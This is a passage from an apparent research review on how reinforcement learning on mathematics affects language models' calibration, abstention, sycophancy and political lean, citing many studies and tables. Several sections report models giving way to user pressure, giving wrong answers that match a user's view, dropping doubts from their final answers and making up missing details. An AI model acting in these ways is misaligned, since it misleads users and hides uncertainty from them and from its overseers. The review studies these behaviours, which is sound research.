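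These comparisons use finished models, so the cause could be supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning rather than training on mathematics. The basic prompt also asked whether one statement "follows from" another, which encourages a strictly logical answer. The researchers' labels for the everyday reading have not been checked against human judgments on a large scale.

The most relevant item for political facts is the word "might". People who hear that a policy might have reduced crime usually infer that it might not have. The reasoning models accepted this kind of inference 2.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the chat models reasoning step by step. A model that takes "might" to mean only "not ruled out" could miss the doubt an expert meant to express. Literal reading could also be useful, for example when a politician mentions a budget cut and a rise in crime together and leaves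 the audience to assume that the cut caused the rise. Ozeki and colleagues tested neither situation.

### How close the tests come to weighing evidence

A few of the tests do involve evidence. In TabFact, one of the knowledge tests that Hu and colleagues used, the model has to determine whether a table supports a statement, much like in the gun-ban task. In PubMedQA, it has to determine what a piece of medical research implies about a question. Murder mysteries and other narrative puzzles require combining scattered clues. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning, apparently on mathematics, slightly lowered accuracy on one type of narrative puzzle, from 25.7% to 23.5%, but the model could barely do these puzzles before the training.

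Each of these tests is meant to give the model all the material it needs, and the right answer is fixed in advance. A user who asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment usually supplies no material, so the model has to find and weigh conflicting studies. That includes judging which comparison groups are sound and allowing for journals' preference for striking results. TabFact and PubMedQA measure almost none of these skills.

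A closer test would give a model two conflicting studies, one clearly better designed, and ask how likely the disputed claim is to be true. Researchers could switch which political side the better study favours and run the test before and after RLVR on mathematics. To score the answers, methodologists would only have to agree on which design is stronger, which is easier than getting economists to agree about the minimum wage.

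## Hedging, declining to answer and giving way to pressure

When good studies conflict, a model should acknowledge that the question is open. It can do this by stating a probability, adding caveats or declining to answer, but a model that does one of these well may do the others badly. For example, a model that adds "experts disagree" to every answer may still state probabilities that are far off, and one that just says "60%" without hedging may be well calibrated.

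Training on mathematics could therefore change how often a model hedges or abstains without improving its calibration. There is good evidence that reasoning models abstain too rarely, but RLVR may cause only a small part of this.

### How the reward removes "I don't know"

GRPO tends to train a model out of saying "I don't know", because an ordinary checker gives that response no reward. Suppose that, of eight attempts at a problem, three are right, three are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.375, so each "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.375, the same as a wrong answer, and the update makes it less likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such rewards discourage declining to answer across all the training problems, so the model tends to answer even when it shouldn't.

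A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, a model with probability *p* of being right expects to earn

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is above zero only when λ is less than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested the rule by training a small Qwen chat model on school arithmetic with GRPO. The original model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight of its trial attempts.

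The high penalty made the model cautious without making it selective about which problems it declined. At a penalty of about 9.4, answering still gives a better expected score than declining if the chance of being right is above 90%, so the model should have kept answering most of the problems it reliably solved. A similar penalty on political questions might make a model decline every question about immigration, including those that official statistics settle.

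### Abstention before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using the PPO algorithm and the usual reward for correct answers only. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. On mathematics problems with no answer, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after. Refusals fell in the other models too. The trained Qwen model also declined only 9% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

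The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded "I don't know" as the answer to those. This raised the Qwen model's refusal rate to 85% on unanswerable mathematics and 99% on unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic fell from 90% to 85%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, and that this carried over from mathematics to facts.

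The carry-over is impressive, but every *answerable* question in the tests was mathematical. A model that had learned to decline anything that didn't look like a solvable mathematics problem would also score 99% on the factual set. To rule this out, the tests would have needed to include factual questions that have answers.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. It combines 20 datasets containing questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and other problems. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A second language model judged the answers, and in a check its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

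The best-known result in AbstentionBench is that reasoning training degrades abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from two pairs of models, compared on recall, the share of questions a model declined to answer among those it should have declined. Average recall was 66% for Llama 3.3 70B and 46% for a reasoning version of it, and 71% for Qwen2.5 32B and 43% for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average drop is therefore 24 percentage points, more than a third of the original recall. But both reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on other models' reasoning traces, so neither pair isolates the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

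The same study contains a more direct test, using the published training stages of the Tülu 3 model family. The smaller model (8 billion parameters) had a recall of 43% after SFT, 53% after preference tuning and 51% after RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 57%, 67% and 66%. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the drop after RLVR as a degradation, but a loss of one or two points is small, especially with an imperfect judge. Preference tuning had a much larger effect, raising recall by 10 points in both models.

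Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions. The table shows how many questions got no usable answer, and gives accuracy and ECE only for questions that all the compared models attempted.

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B chat | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
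| 14B, SFT then RLVR | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, SFT then RLVR | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

As with the 14B models, nearly all of the 32B models' abstention had disappeared before RLVR began. At both sizes, the later models answered many more questions but were no more accurate on those the earlier models had also answered. DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer questions unanswered than V3, though this compares two products.

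RLVR could still be an indirect cause. The SFT examples for the Qwen models came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with RLVR. If that training had taught R1 to always answer, the smaller models could have learned to do the same by imitating R1. The Tülu and Qwen results make it unlikely that a final round of RLVR is always the main cause, but Shi and colleagues' results show that it can be a large one.

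### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Thinking for longer doesn't reliably restore abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 63% of science questions with missing context at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Its average across the whole benchmark was 66%, about the same as that of several ordinary chat models, so reasoning models aren't necessarily bad at abstaining.

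The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out. In one example, s1.1 made up a missing detail and then solved the problem as though the user had supplied it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not report this. On political questions, researchers and users who read only the final answer may therefore miss uncertainty that the model wrote down in its working.

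Newer work suggests a different reward can fix much of this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models kept reasoning after identifying what information was missing. Rewarding them for efficiently working out whether a task gave enough information improved abstention in four model families. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining unanswerable questions and correctly explaining what was missing. The model improved greatly on those questions and still did well on answerable ones.

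Saying what information is missing would be useful on political questions. If a user asks whether crime rose "under the new policy", the model could ask which city and which offence the user means. But a checker can't confirm that the evidence on the minimum wage is too thin for a definite answer as easily as it can confirm that someone deleted a number from an exercise.

### When the user pushes back

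A model's doubts and correct answers are of limited use if it abandons them whenever a user objects. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from eight developers with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, after which the user pushed a particular answer three times. The researchers counted how often the model endorsed that answer in its last reply, excluding conversations where it had done so before any push.

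The models gave way in only 1.3% of conversations about simple facts, such as the boiling point of water, but in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles that required combining many clues. Most of the concessions on puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually solved, compared with 35.5% for puzzles they usually failed.

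Yang and colleagues reran two models, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, at maximum reasoning. Both solved nearly all the puzzles, and neither adopted a pushed answer in any conversation about puzzles or systems of equations (0 of 548 and 0 of 648). With reasoning off, their rates on the hard puzzles had been 19.2% and 12.5%. This comparison overstates Claude's improvement, because some of its replies on the largest problems exceeded the length limit and were excluded. On conversations available in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points. These results concern thinking time, and suggest that thinking helped mainly by letting the models find the answer themselves.

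Opinion questions have no answer to find. The study included 20 questions about abortion, euthanasia, guns, immigration and online speech, with the user pushing a progressive stance on half and a conservative one on the other half. It also included personal choices, such as whether to unwind with a bath or a walk. With reasoning off, the models endorsed the user's position at these rates:

| Model | Contested policy, last reply | Contested policy, any reply after a push | Personal choice, last reply |
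|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 44.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.6% | 8.1% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 8.5% | 11.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 16.8% | 21.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.4% | 36.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.4% | 55.5% | 97.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low policy figures to a "neutrality guardrail", training that teaches a model not to take sides. They infer this from the models' behaviour rather than from training records. Gemini's results fit this explanation best, since it agreed with almost any personal choice but hardly ever with a policy stance. Grok was also the hardest to move on personal choices, so some of its resistance may not be specific to policy.

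At maximum reasoning, Claude's endorsement of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's barely changed (91.0% to 89.6%). Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect of reasoning on opinion questions varies, and results from only two models can't support a much stronger conclusion.

Contested empirical claims fall somewhere between the puzzles and the opinions. A model that has learned the FBI's figures should be able to keep its answer about crime in 2025 under pressure. More reasoning won't produce a decisive answer on the minimum wage, so there the model is more like one that can't solve the puzzle.

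Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, included one contested empirical claim, that human activity is the main cause of climate change. They told six models what the user believed and then asked a yes-or-no question. When the prompt stated only the belief, the answers agreed with it 54.0% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would have agreed 50% of the time, because the user was right in half the prompts. When the prompt also asked for evidence supporting or challenging the user's view, the answers went in the requested direction 62.7% of the time.

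That second figure is worse than it sounds, because going along with the request meant giving the correct answer in half the prompts and the wrong answer in the other half. Even if the models complied every time the user wanted the correct answer, they must have given the wrong one in at least a quarter of the remaining cases. For the sum of a triangle's angles, the same calculation gives at least half. Some models justified their answers by bringing in curved geometry, where the usual rule fails. Knowing more mathematics can evidently help a model justify the answer a user asked for. A model might also have treated the request as a debating exercise, in which case a wrong "yes" or "no" isn't quite giving way to the user.

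Users can also build a false claim into a question. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, although the party supports them. A Llama model replied that many voters were angry about the AfD's opposition. The study covered only older models without reasoning training, but its loaded questions would suit a comparison of models before and after RLVR because each question has a known correction.

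### Caveats about evidence and caveats about politics

Some hedging reflects weak evidence, and some reflects a rule that a developer trained in for political topics. A model can stay neutral on politics without reliably acknowledging when an answer is unknown. Yang and colleagues also asked about quantities that nobody has measured, such as the exact number of stars in a particular galaxy. Gemini-3-Flash accepted the user's invented figure in 35.6% of those conversations, although it hardly ever endorsed a political stance.

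Comparing how often a model hedges on weakly and well-supported claims can separate the two kinds of hedging. For example, a model might add caveats to 70% of weakly supported medical claims and 20% of well-supported ones, but to 80% of claims about immigration regardless of the evidence. Its medical caveats would help readers judge the evidence, while its immigration caveats would mostly reflect the topic. Readers would lose little if mathematics training halved the caveats on immigration, but they would lose a useful warning if it cut the caveats on weakly supported medical claims to 20%. The overall hedging rate would fall in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

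*AbstentionBench* can't make this distinction on political facts. It includes questions labelled controversial, and its judge counts a many-sided answer to a subjective question as a successful abstention. That is reasonable for questions about values, but under the same rule a model that correctly and plainly said that crime fell in 2025 would fail if someone had labelled the question controversial.

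The wording of the prompt also affects hedging. In Adas and colleagues' study, balanced answers, which included refusals and hedges, made up 0 to 11% of responses, depending on the topic, model and setting. The prompt told the models to "Answer Yes or No", so these figures don't show how often they would hedge in ordinary use. The balanced answers were concentrated on abortion and LGBT rights. The models were generally willing to answer yes or no when asked whether Averroes was the greatest philosopher in history, which is also a matter of opinion. This pattern looks more like a rule about sensitive topics than a response to uncertainty.

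Three of the models in that study ran at both medium and high reasoning effort, and the setting made almost no difference to how far they followed the user's framing. Both settings left reasoning on, so the comparison can't show how the models would behave without it.

Researchers usually have another language model judge the hedging, which adds another source of error. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged nine models on their verdicts, including verdicts on whether answers to political prompts hedged. Expressing mild doubt changed 11.9% of the yes-or-no verdicts on hedging, and falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 54.0%. Evaluations don't normally challenge the judge's verdicts, so the 2–9% of verdicts that changed under harmless repetition or rewording, averaged over all the study's tasks, is a better guide to everyday noise. But the political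 prompts had no agreed correct labels, so even a perfectly consistent judge could count a necessary caveat as evasion.

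## How political answers change from one training stage to the next

The most direct test would be to train one model by RLVR on mathematics or code alone and ask it the same political questions before and after. Nobody seems to have published such a test for political facts, policy opinions or the model's confidence in either. The mathematics-only and code-only versions of Olmo 3 would be suitable for it.

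*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) tested models' answers before and after training, but not on political questions. It trained models by reinforcement learning on school arithmetic or common-sense questions, then had GPT-4o compare their answers to a set of safety prompts with those of the original models. GPT-4o preferred the trained models' answers about half the time, which the paper takes as a sign that the training had not amplified bias. But an even split could also result from changes that cancelled each other out. The reward also came from the model's own feedback instead of an answer key.

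The remaining evidence comes mostly from checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save after each stage. Comparing the checkpoints before and after RLVR isolates the effect of that stage, but the stage often includes more than mathematics and code.

### Olmo 3's opinions on policy

The fullest political study of this kind is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues. They compared the political content of Olmo 3's training data with the opinions of the 7-billion-parameter chat version at each stage. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents per stage, excluding the code and mathematics portions of the pretraining data. Two mid-sized language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

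| Stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation of model's stances with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| RLVR | not analysed | not analysed | not analysed | 0.93 (with the preference data) |

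The labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had classified, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the surplus of left-leaning documents may be larger than the table shows.

To measure the political stance of the model's own answers, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversed version, and paired each wording with 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers within each of eight policy areas, on a scale from −1 (always opposed) to +1 (always in favour).

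They scored the training data in the same eight areas by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total. If 60 documents supported a larger welfare state and 20 opposed it, the score would be 40 ÷ 80, or +0.5.

At every checkpoint, the model's answers favoured a larger welfare state, more environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They opposed free-market economics, strict migration rules and tight public finances, and showed no strong leaning on law and order. The strength of these stances varied between checkpoints. The base model's answers already showed the same pattern, but less consistently.

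The last training stage is the most relevant here because its data is mainly mathematics and code, according to Ceron and colleagues, who did not analyse that data. The model's stances had a correlation of 0.93 with the preference data both before and after this stage, so the pattern of its political opinions stayed roughly the same. Ettinger and colleagues report that this stage raised the same model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 20.4% to 32.5%.

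This is the best available evidence on RLVR and political opinions, but a correlation does not detect a proportional change in the strength of all the stances. If the last stage had made all eight stances 50% stronger, the model would have leaned further left, but the correlation would still have been 0.93. The estimate is also imprecise because it covers only eight policy areas, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.99.

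The correlations also cannot identify which data shaped the model. The documents lean the same way at every stage, so a model that had absorbed its opinions entirely from pretraining would also match the SFT and preference data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier Olmo model's views on 32 Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. However, the comparison had little data, since only 15 of the cases had relevant documents in the SFT data and 10 in the preference data.

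Ceron and colleagues tested the policy opinions of one small chat model. Their results do not directly show whether the model's beliefs about crime or wages became more accurate, or whether its confidence in them became better calibrated.

### What it takes to change a model's opinions

Other experiments help explain why a model's opinions might persist through mathematics training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

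SFT had a large, early effect that depended on the training examples. After one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, raised supportive answers by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions, but each shift matched the most common stance in the relevant examples, which were 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

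Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed little. This is truer of abortion than of climate change, where supportive answers rose by 20 points with one method (PPO) and 27 with another (SimPO). Still, they explain convincingly that the changes were often small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in tone, length or style, and seldom in opinion. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO changed the model's opinions much more. PPO still hardly changed them, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

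The same reasoning applies to RLVR on mathematics, where a model's political opinions don't affect the reward. This fits what Ceron and colleagues found, although Bhatia and colleagues did not test RLVR.

Even reinforcement learning that rewards opinions directly can fail to undo an existing lean. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0% to 100%, and compared SFT alone with sequences that added DPO, GRPO or both. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix removed any lean the model had acquired, but DPO on an even mix left most of it in place. For some strongly partisan models, no mix of opinions restored the balance when the sequence included GRPO.

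A likely reason is that GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, and a model that gives the Republican answer 99% of the time will usually give it in all eight attempts. RLVR on mathematics doesn't score political answers, so it is even less likely to correct a lean from earlier training stages.

### How a lean can travel through mathematics

Written solutions to mathematics problems can carry a political lean from one model to another, even if the problems have no political content. Liu and colleagues showed this by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's answers. They prepared pairs of teachers with opposite leanings, such as one that mostly gave Democratic answers and one that mostly gave Republican answers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a general dataset, and the researchers trained smaller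 students on those answers alone.

Student models trained on a Democratic-leaning teacher's solutions to GSM8K, one of the datasets, which consists of school arithmetic problems, gave more Democratic answers to the survey questions than those trained on a Republican-leaning teacher's solutions. Liu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for every general dataset, kind of student model and method of training the teachers. It is still unclear how the solutions pass on the teacher's political lean.

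The experiment tested imitation, so it doesn't show that RLVR has this effect. It also compared two groups of students that both practised arithmetic, so any effect of the arithmetic cancels out. In RLVR, a model trains on its own attempts, so there is no teacher. But many reasoning models imitate another model's worked solutions before RLVR starts, and some, such as the R1-Distill models, skip RLVR entirely. If such a model became more left-leaning after "training on mathematics", the cause could be the model that wrote the solutions.

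Preference tuning can have side effects of the same kind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through its training and measured how often it agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after preference tuning and stayed high through RLVR. Half of the preference pairs simply ranked a large model's answer above a small model's. Nobody had selected these pairs for agreement with users, but they raised the rate more than the pairs that GPT had judged.

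So a model's political answers may change even when its training data has no political content. Sycophancy matters here because a model that agrees too readily will tell Democrats and Republicans different things about the same facts. In this case, though, the change came before RLVR, and RLVR at least didn't reverse it.

### Judging whether political claims are true

Only one of the stage-by-stage studies tested models on factual claims with known answers. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, took claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true or false and presented them as social media posts. They gave each post an invented profile so they could change the poster's job or party while keeping the claim the same. They then measured the probability the model assigned to "false" as its next word.

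Post-training as a whole widened the gap between how likely false claims and true claims were rated to be false. For Tülu 3 70B, whose training ends with RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following, the gap grew from 0.85 to 1.40 on a scale based on the normal distribution. For example, if the base model gave a typical false claim a 66% chance of being false and a typical true claim a 34% chance, the final model would give them 76% and 24%.

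The wider gap may partly reflect greater confidence rather than better judgment of political facts. A model that simply moved every probability further from 50% would widen the gap without ranking claims any more accurately. That change would improve the model's calibration if it had started out underconfident and worsen it if it had started out overconfident. The size of the gap isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

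AlDahoul and Zaki mainly wanted to know whether models are more doubtful of posters with lower-status jobs. In Tülu 3 70B, the difference in doubt between pairs of jobs such as line cook and accountant had shifted against the lower-status poster by a total of 0.012 after SFT, 0.016 after preference tuning and 0.021 after RLVR. The full shift is worth less than one percentage point, of which RLVR added about a fifth of a point. In Olmo 2 32B, the shift in the model's answers had all happened by the end of SFT.

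A smaller analysis varied the poster's party on 552 claims with no partisan content. Over post-training, Tülu 3 70B moved towards doubting posts by a "Proud Republican" more than identical posts by a "Proud Democrat", by up to about 2.5 percentage points. Meta's post-training of the same base model produced a smaller shift in that direction, and Olmo 2 32B moved slightly the other way. AlDahoul and Zaki report only the total change in these party results between the first and last checkpoints. They also ran the SFT and preference-tuning checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B, so it should be possible to calculate how much of its party shift came from RLVR.

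In their study, training also changed how models reacted to details irrelevant to the truth, such as an emoji of the poster's favourite colour. One of these changes reached 0.029, which is larger than the effect of the poster's job. If someone ran the missing experiment and RLVR on mathematics moved a model's political answers by one point, researchers would need to check that the training hadn't changed its reactions to details like favourite colours just as much.

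### Repeated answers and the meaning of "some"

Two further studies tested Olmo 3 before and after RLVR on questions unrelated to politics. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter model 4,442 prompts of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. The base model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the prompts. That share rose to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after RLVR.

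The researchers also asked each question in 30 everyday settings, for example by asking which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. After SFT, the model chose the monarch every time when asked directly and 93% of the time in the new settings, but it picked 42 as its random number in 73% of direct replies and only 13% of the reworded ones. The model kept the same favourite after rewording on 10.8% of prompts after SFT and 12.6% after RLVR, so nearly all of the growth in favourites was in answers that depended on the wording. The favourites it kept were also more likely to match the base model's.

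This is a problem for studies that measure confidence by repeating a question. If RLVR has the same effect on political questions, a model could seem more certain that crime fell without holding the belief any more firmly. Rewording the question would reveal the difference. But the butterfly question has no correct answer, so the study can't show what happens when a model has evidence to draw on. Vo and colleagues also didn't separate mathematics from the rest of the RLVR data.

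*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models understand the word "some", and includes a version trained with RLVR on mathematics alone. People who hear that some boys play usually conclude that not all of them do, although in formal logic the sentence is still true if they all do. A related habit could affect political answers, since a reader who learns that some studies found job losses will normally assume that others did not. The table shows how often each checkpoint took "some" to imply "not all" when answering without thinking.

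| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, reasoning version | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| Olmo 3, RLVR on mathematics only | 75.6% | no such stage | no such stage | 78.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | not reported | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

RLVR on mathematics alone barely changed how often the model chose the everyday reading, whereas SFT on long reasoning nearly halved that rate. That suggests models learn to read literally by imitating reasoning text, not by being rewarded for correct answers. But in the other rows, the RLVR stage made Olmo 2 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 noticeably more literal, so the reward may also play a part.

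The training data may be part of the explanation, since RLVR for Olmo 3's reasoning version also covers instruction-following and general chat. The starting point probably matters too. When the developers trained the base model directly on a mixture of subjects, the everyday reading rose to 94.9%, whereas it fell for the reasoning version.

The comparison with politics is loose, because both readings of "some" are legitimate and neither favours a party. But it does affect how to interpret the missing experiment. If someone runs it on the mathematics-only version of Olmo 3 and finds no change in political answers, that wouldn't rule out a change in a reasoning model that had been through SFT and preference tuning first.

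### Does rewarding truth move a model to the left?

If developers rewarded true statements about the world as RLVR rewards correct answers to maths problems, the reward itself might have a political effect. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility on reward models, which score text and often supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

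They trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, to score true statements above false ones. They trained each size separately on four datasets: TruthfulQA (a varied set of questions that models tend to answer falsely), claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

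The lean usually grew with model size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, report a similar trend in finished chat models, which they compared with German parties' positions.

Eleven out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds because the cases are not independent. All twelve reward models came from one family and scored the same statements, so a quirk in the family or the statements would show up in almost every result.

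Fulay and colleagues searched the truth datasets for political content that could have slanted them. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed this content before training, and the lean still appeared. The search may have missed subtler material, but there can't have been much openly political text left.

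Another possibility is that the models had learned a style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, a reward model could give right-leaning statements lower scores whatever they claimed. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that used only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the result for that dataset, but it didn't reproduce the lean on the other three. However, a larger model can detect tone and other features that three-word runs miss, and GPT-3.5 wrote all of the political statements and may have made one side's sound more careful.

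The left-leaning statements might also have been more accurate. Fulay and colleagues didn't check this, and many political statements, such as calls for higher taxes, are neither true nor false. Their results by topic count somewhat against this explanation. If accuracy were the main cause, the lean should be unusually strong on climate change, where the scientific evidence clearly favours one side. But in the truth-trained models, the lean on climate change was close to the average. It was strongest on labour unions, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty, which are largely disputes about values.

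A fourth explanation, which now seems at least as plausible, is that the lean may already have been in the Pythia models before they were trained on truth. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models in general inherit biases this way. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's pretraining text. However, the one Pythia model whose opinions they tested had weak and inconsistent views, and slightly favoured stricter migration rules.

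Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in three existing reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences, so the lean isn't unique to models trained on truth. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, or used the truth-trained reward models to train a chat model and then tested its political answers. A useful control would train the same Pythia models to score something unrelated to truth, such as correct grammar. If those models leaned left just as much, rewarding truth would not be the cause.

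## Reasoning and non-reasoning models compared on political questions

Researchers, journalists and AI companies have published many political tests of finished models, which are much easier to test than training stages. A few of these tests compare a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model, but most compare one company's model with another's. Nearly all measure opinions, tone or balance, so we can learn more from them about political lean and hedging than about calibration.

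### Models from the same company

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The prompts on border policy range from one that calls enforcement racist to one that calls immigration an invasion, with a neutral one about the border's role in between. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1 and penalised five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one of several legitimate views, and refusing without good reason.

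The reasoning model o3 scored 0.138, worse than the chat model GPT-4o's 0.107. OpenAI calls these "worst-case" scores but doesn't define the term. The newer GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking both scored about 30% lower than the earlier models.

The gap between o3 and GPT-4o suggests that reasoning training doesn't automatically make political answers more balanced. It doesn't establish that the training made them less balanced, because the two products probably also differ in preference tuning, which affects tone much more directly. GPT-5 thinking, also a reasoning model, did well, but GPT-5 instant improved by about as much, so the most likely cause is something they share. OpenAI built the test partly for use in training, and the GPT-5 models' lower scores may reflect work on the faults it penalises.

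The score also doesn't measure the direction of bias. A model that echoed angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score badly without leaning either way, so o3's result isn't evidence of a stronger partisan lean. OpenAI did find that strongly worded liberal prompts distorted the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show any political bias, but most replies presumably have nothing to do with politics.

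*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) allows another comparison, between two DeepSeek models. It scored six models on 300 prompts about world politics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the worst score, 0.359, compared with 0.262 for DeepSeek Chat. But DeepSeek Chat answered only about 38 of the prompts (12.7%), while R1 answered nearly all. Refusals mostly didn't count towards the score, so R1's average includes many sensitive questions that DeepSeek Chat didn't answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.225, between two Claude models without reasoning training (0.208 and 0.238), so the scores don't neatly separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones.

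It is also doubtful whether the score measures bias. Chen's formula is

score = 0.45 × partisanship + 0.25 × (1 − relevance) + 0.25 × strength of emotional tone + 0.05 × (1 − objectivity)

with each ingredient running from 0 to 1. An accurate, relevant and impartial account of a massacre could easily get 0.9 for negative tone, which alone would give it a score of 0.225, the same as o1's average.

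### More thinking in the same model

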